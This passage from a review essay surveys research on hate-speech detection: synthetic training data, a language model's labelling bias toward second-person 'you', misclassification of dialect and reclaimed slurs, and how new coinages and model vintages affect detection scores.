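Synthetic text has worked better as a supplement to human data. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on human posts from each of five hate-speech datasets, then used it to generate new posts. A classifier discarded about two thirds of the supposedly hateful ones as not hateful enough. They added the rest, with an equal number of harmless synthetic posts, to the human data.

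With 240,000 added posts, the F1 score of a BERT detector rose by about 10% on average, mostly because it missed fewer hateful posts. When the detector trained on four datasets and faced the fifth, it improved in four cases out of five. (In the fifth case, the published baseline is identical to one from a different test, so it may be an error.)

GPT-2 also generated hateful uses of words such as "barbarians" and "deranged" that were missing from the labelled posts. These uses presumably came from its pretraining on web text, years before people could polish their posts with chatbots. A generator can fill such gaps only if its pretraining data included the missing uses, so this remedy could weaken if they disappear from the web.

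#### Variety through invented speakers

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used no human-written training posts in *PersonaHate*. They collected 457,000 short descriptions of imaginary speakers, more than half of them inferred from hateful 4chan posts, and chose 2,285 that differed as much as possible from one another. Eight language models then wrote positive and negative remarks about 34 groups of people in the voices of these speakers. Six automatic judges voted on whether each remark was hateful. The final training set has 67,452 remarks, half of them hateful.

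A detector with 184 million parameters, trained only on this set, averaged an F1 score of 77.5 out of 100 on four other datasets. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.6 on the same tests but was 96 times slower.

Variety mattered more than volume in tests with smaller training sets. Training on 2,000 remarks by eight models about all 34 groups gave an average score of 72.6, about the same as the 72.4 from 10,000 remarks by one model about five groups.

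However, one of the four test datasets, HateBenchSet, is machine-written too. The table lists it separately from the other three, which contain posts by people. The first four models were already hate-speech or toxicity detectors, while Llama-3.1-8B is a general model.

| Model | Machine-written test, before and after PersonaHate | Average of three human-written tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
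| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

Synthetic examples improved detectors already trained on human examples, but almost all of the improvement was on machine-written text. They helped the general model about equally on human-written and machine-written text, perhaps because they taught it what the task was.

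These studies made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Pletenev and colleagues compared synthetic text with human text and found the synthetic text worse. Wullach and colleagues added synthetic text to human text and found that it helped. Zhang and colleagues mostly compared training on synthetic text with no further training, and didn't test whether 67,000 human posts would have done better.

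A machine-written test can also make a detector look better than it is. Becker and colleagues tested eight detectors, which had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.84 on machine-written text and between 0.47 and 0.66 on human posts. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers set thresholds and prepared the human labels. Detoxify's original version scored 0.58 on the human posts in their tests, but 0.72 on the same collection in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

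### When models do the labelling

Developers who have real posts but no labels can ask a language model to label the posts. Yue and Vance found that current models mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity when they do this.

The researchers used 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human raters did. By that standard, 7.6% of the comments were toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% when given the same question and definitions as the raters.

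Haiku was more likely to wrongly flag a comment as toxic if it contained many second-person words, such as "you". Among comments that the raters had judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, checked against the others, flagged 6% and 10%.

Comments that address someone might be ruder, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, changing "you" to "they" lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

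The edit also made Haiku miss more abuse. Of the toxic comments containing "you", it flagged 74.0% before the edit and 65.1% after.

All seven language models in the study had this bias. Even when the researchers limited each model to flagging as many comments as the raters did, it was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four second-person words as one with none. Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots.

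Yue and Vance tried two obvious remedies, but both made Haiku's labels exaggerate the toxicity of deep replies even more. One was telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, and the other was showing it the comment each reply was answering.

A classifier trained on such labels would probably be more likely to flag comments that use direct address, which is common in ordinary arguments. The bias could also make polished comments look safer than they are. In the comment about the bridge, the assistant replaced "youse all knew it" with "everyone here was aware of that", which removed the second person along with the dialect. The study didn't count "youse" as a second-person word, so we don't know whether it affects models in the same way.

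### Dialect and in-group slang

Classifiers were wrongly flagging dialect well before ChatGPT. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from human labels. Annotators were much less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

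The problem persists in software that people use today. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a popular toxicity model and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. Its average score for identity-based hate was 8.8 times as high.

Slang used within a community causes similar errors. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a collection of harmless examples of queer slang. A version of HateBERT flagged 31% of them as toxic, and a simpler classifier used to filter the pretraining corpus Dolma flagged 8%. Such a filter can also keep friendly uses of these words out of the corpus.

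Preference training may add to the bias. It often relies on reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models matched human preferences 4% less well on average for African American English, and often scored text in the dialect lower.

None of these studies varied the amount of dialect in a model's pretraining data. The annotation results suggest that adding more dialect wouldn't be enough to prevent errors, because a classifier can process a sentence correctly and still reproduce an annotator's mistake.

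### Reclaimed and quoted slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether eight language models and Perspective could tell slurs reclaimed to express affection or pride from slurs used derogatorily. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, labeled by members of the groups the slurs target.

The models' agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. It was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every model scored below 0. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt defined both kinds of use.

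People disagreed about these posts too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and measured agreement between annotators on a similar scale, finding 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word. The models also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Chance and Chang suggest that current systems favour the language of dominant groups. This may be true, but some of the difference probably comes from majority labels that are barely more consistent than chance.

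The test was also unfair to some of the systems. WildGuard was designed to check requests to chatbots and doesn't classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers counted each of its flags as a "derogatory" label, and it flagged every reclaimed use. A platform that used WildGuard to filter ordinary posts would still have removed all the reclaimed uses.

Adding a prompt rule that allowed reclaimed language helped Google's ShieldGemma only somewhat. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it flagged fewer friendly posts but became more likely to miss real abuse.

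The models in this test date mainly from 2024. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. GLM, a Chinese model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. Another model, MiniMax, misjudged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to oppose it, even though its explanations mentioned the quotation.

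### New words and coded slang

People can evade moderation by replacing a slur with an innocent-looking word, then switching to another when moderators catch on. Words also become insults without anyone trying to evade moderation. "Gammon", a kind of ham, became a British political insult, and a model trained mostly on text with the older meaning may classify an insulting post as one about food.

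*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years but better at recognizing harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022. The researchers argue that models rely on older associations between words and miss newer ones.

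Much of that decline can be explained by hateful posts becoming rarer in the data. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post, and its scores for harmless posts imply that the hateful share fell from about half in 2017 to under a third in 2022. F1 for hateful posts falls as they become rarer, even if a model catches the same fraction of them and wrongly flags the same fraction of harmless posts. If both fractions had stayed the same for GPT-4o between the two years, its score would still have dropped to about 0.63, which leaves only a small decline for changing language to explain.

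The second experiment in *Hatevolution* gives better evidence that new words make models classify text inconsistently. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage that kept the meaning. GPT-4o changed its classification of the sentence as hateful or not hateful in 9.4% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 14.9%. The coinages were mostly ordinary words such as "doomscrolling", so words that people choose to deceive moderators could cause more errors.

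A model can also miss a new kind of hate even when its training data covered the topic. In PersonaHate's test on recent topics, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.9 for anti-Asian hate but only 29.8 for hate related to masks, although its training data presumably included a great deal about the pandemic. The low score may be due to the definition of hate speech that Zhang and colleagues used when they asked models to label text. It was based on characteristics such as race, religion and disability, and an insult to people who wear masks fits none of these.

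Fine-tuning on 540 synthetic examples about the new topics raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall score from 61.0 to 76.7. This fits the earlier finding that recent labelled examples matter more than a recent crawl. But someone still has to notice a new code word before a model can write examples of it.

### Do newer models recognize abuse less well?

If rewritten web text were already damaging moderation, models trained on later crawls might do worse on a fixed set of human posts. The cleanest test would compare two models that differ only in the date of their pretraining text, but the available comparisons are between commercial and open models that differ in many other ways.

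*Hatevolution* found that GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-3.5 for both hateful and harmless posts in every year from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and GPT-3.5's ended in September 2021. But GPT-4o is a stronger model in general, and by October 2023 people had been using ChatGPT for less than a year.

PersonaHate's results include more recent models. The table gives F1 scores on its three human-written datasets for models that the researchers did not train further on hate speech.

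| Model | Year released | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2024 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 87.5 | 69.9 | 48.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 75.4 | 80.2 | 72.2 | 75.9 |
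| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 75.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2026 | 83.6 | 77.8 | 62.1 | 74.5 |

Both models from 2026 have lower averages than both from 2024, as expected if rare language is eroding, but the models more likely differ in what they classify as hate speech. The 2026 models do better on HateXplain and worse on the other two datasets, whereas a model that had lost the meaning of slurs would probably do worse on all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores also suggest a difference in classification, since it has the highest score on HateXplain and by far the lowest on Measuring Hate Speech.

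Changes in later training can produce such differences. Kath and colleagues describe research in which models trained to follow instructions flagged too little text as abusive, while models that also had preference training flagged too much. A developer can raise or lower a benchmark score by adjusting this balance, without changing what the model has learned about language.

Better models could also hide a real loss. A larger model may work out an unfamiliar insult from its context, and developers can add labelled abuse after pretraining. The three datasets have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. The datasets also contain only older posts, so a model could do well on all three and still misunderstand an insult invented last year.

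The most recent figures come from Yue and Vance, who tested newer models than those in the table. When each model flagged about as many comments as the human raters did, agreement with the raters (Cohen's kappa) was 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.31 for Haiku 5.5, and 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.
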